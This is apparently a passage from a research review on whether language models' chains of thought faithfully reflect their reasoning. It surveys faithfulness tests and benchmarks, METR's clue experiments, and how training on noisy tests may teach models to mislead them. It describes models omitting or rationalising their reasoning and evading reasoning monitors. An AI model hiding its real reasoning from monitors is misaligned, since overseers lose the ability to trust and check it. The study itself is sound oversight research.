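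Every test failed to beat the 50% expected from guessing on at least one combination of task and model. Replacing the text with filler picked the right explanation 82% of the time for one model on a fact-checking task, but only 28% for the other. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of eight comparisons. The edits didn't always work, especially on a task about analogies, so some of the pairs may have had the wrong labels. The scoring also counted ties as failures, which helps explain why yes/no versions of the tests scored close to zero.

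The second way is to ask people, as in *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where two experts labeled over 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful based on visible signs such as skipped steps and contradictions. Tests that alter the text worked fairly well on algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before, but became unreliable when the reasoning contained redundancy.

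Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed these labels in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* using AUROC, the probability that a test of faithfulness scores a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. A test that removes one step at a time scored 0.349, worse than guessing. Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, whereas the answer may depend more on each step when the text is a rationalisation.

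Calling a text unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any test that used a fixed calculation. A language model acting as a judge reached 0.782. But the judge and the experts read the same text, so they may have reacted to the same signs of bad reasoning, whether or not those signs show how the model that wrote the text reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human judgement to measure faithfulness applies here too.

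The third way is to design tasks in which the output shows what the model must have computed. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva did this in BonaFide, a benchmark from May 2026 with 3,066 chains of thought whose labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. Most of the tests they evaluated performed close to chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.70, which means that if it were given pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful chain, it would rank three out of ten pairs in the wrong order.

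These results weaken the evidence from FaithMATE. When a noisy test picks the best and worst of 40 texts, it tends to pick those where its errors are largest. Training on these texts may teach the model to produce whatever misleads the test. Two tests with different flaws could then pull the model in different directions, even if the properties they are supposed to measure are compatible. Sun and colleagues say they are measuring how far the tests agree, not whether they are valid. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends evaluating the tests as a family instead of treating them as interchangeable. That would reveal disagreements, but it wouldn't show which test was right.

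### Clues that a model can't use without writing

Most hint experiments use hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post about Anthropic's 2025 study of hints, argued that the models left out little reasoning in these cases. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested what happens when the unwritten reasoning would have to be longer.

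The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, each with a clue to the answer. Some clues took several steps to work out. For example, one gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, which has 54. The problems had whole-number answers and no multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

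METR collected 21,272 chains of thought for clues that the models couldn't work out without writing out their reasoning. Only three plausibly failed both to show the model's main reasoning steps and to mention the clue. The text therefore met several demands together, since the models needed it to get the answer and it nearly always either showed how they got it or acknowledged the clue.

This standard is weaker than causal completeness, because a text could pass even if it omits where the calculation came from. METR gives the example of a model that says it saw the numbers in a dream, then correctly does the arithmetic from the clue. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful, even with hard clues.

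The figure of three may also be too low. OpenAI's o3 screened the texts first, and the researchers checked by hand only those it marked as unfaithful, so they would have missed any omissions it did not flag. They also wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, which could have made the models mention them more often. Still, the text was useful even when incomplete. Another detector, which was given the problem and the model's text but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases without one.

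### What would distinguish a conflict from measurement error?

The first step would be to try the tests on a system known to have both properties. The Python program is one candidate, since its output changes when the numbers change but not when the names do. If a pair of tests showed a trade-off there, the tests would be at fault. Researchers can also introduce a known failure and see whether a test detects it. Liu and colleagues tested their own measure this way by creating hidden dependence between steps, and the measure responded as they intended.

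Once tests pass such checks, researchers could train models for both properties at once. One model that did well on both would show that the properties don't always conflict, even if many other models did badly. Repeated failures would only suggest a conflict, because a better training method might still succeed.

Evidence of a conflict would be stronger if no training method could reduce the two failures combined below some minimum, and if that minimum changed in the way a theorem predicted. In the fairness results, the minimum depends on the prediction error and the difference between the groups. Under the candidate theorem about sufficiency and disclosure, the minimum should fall by one bit each time the number of different meanings a text can express doubles, until it reaches zero. If the minimum stayed the same when researchers allowed longer texts but changed when they used a different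 paraphraser or judge, measurement error would be the more likely explanation.
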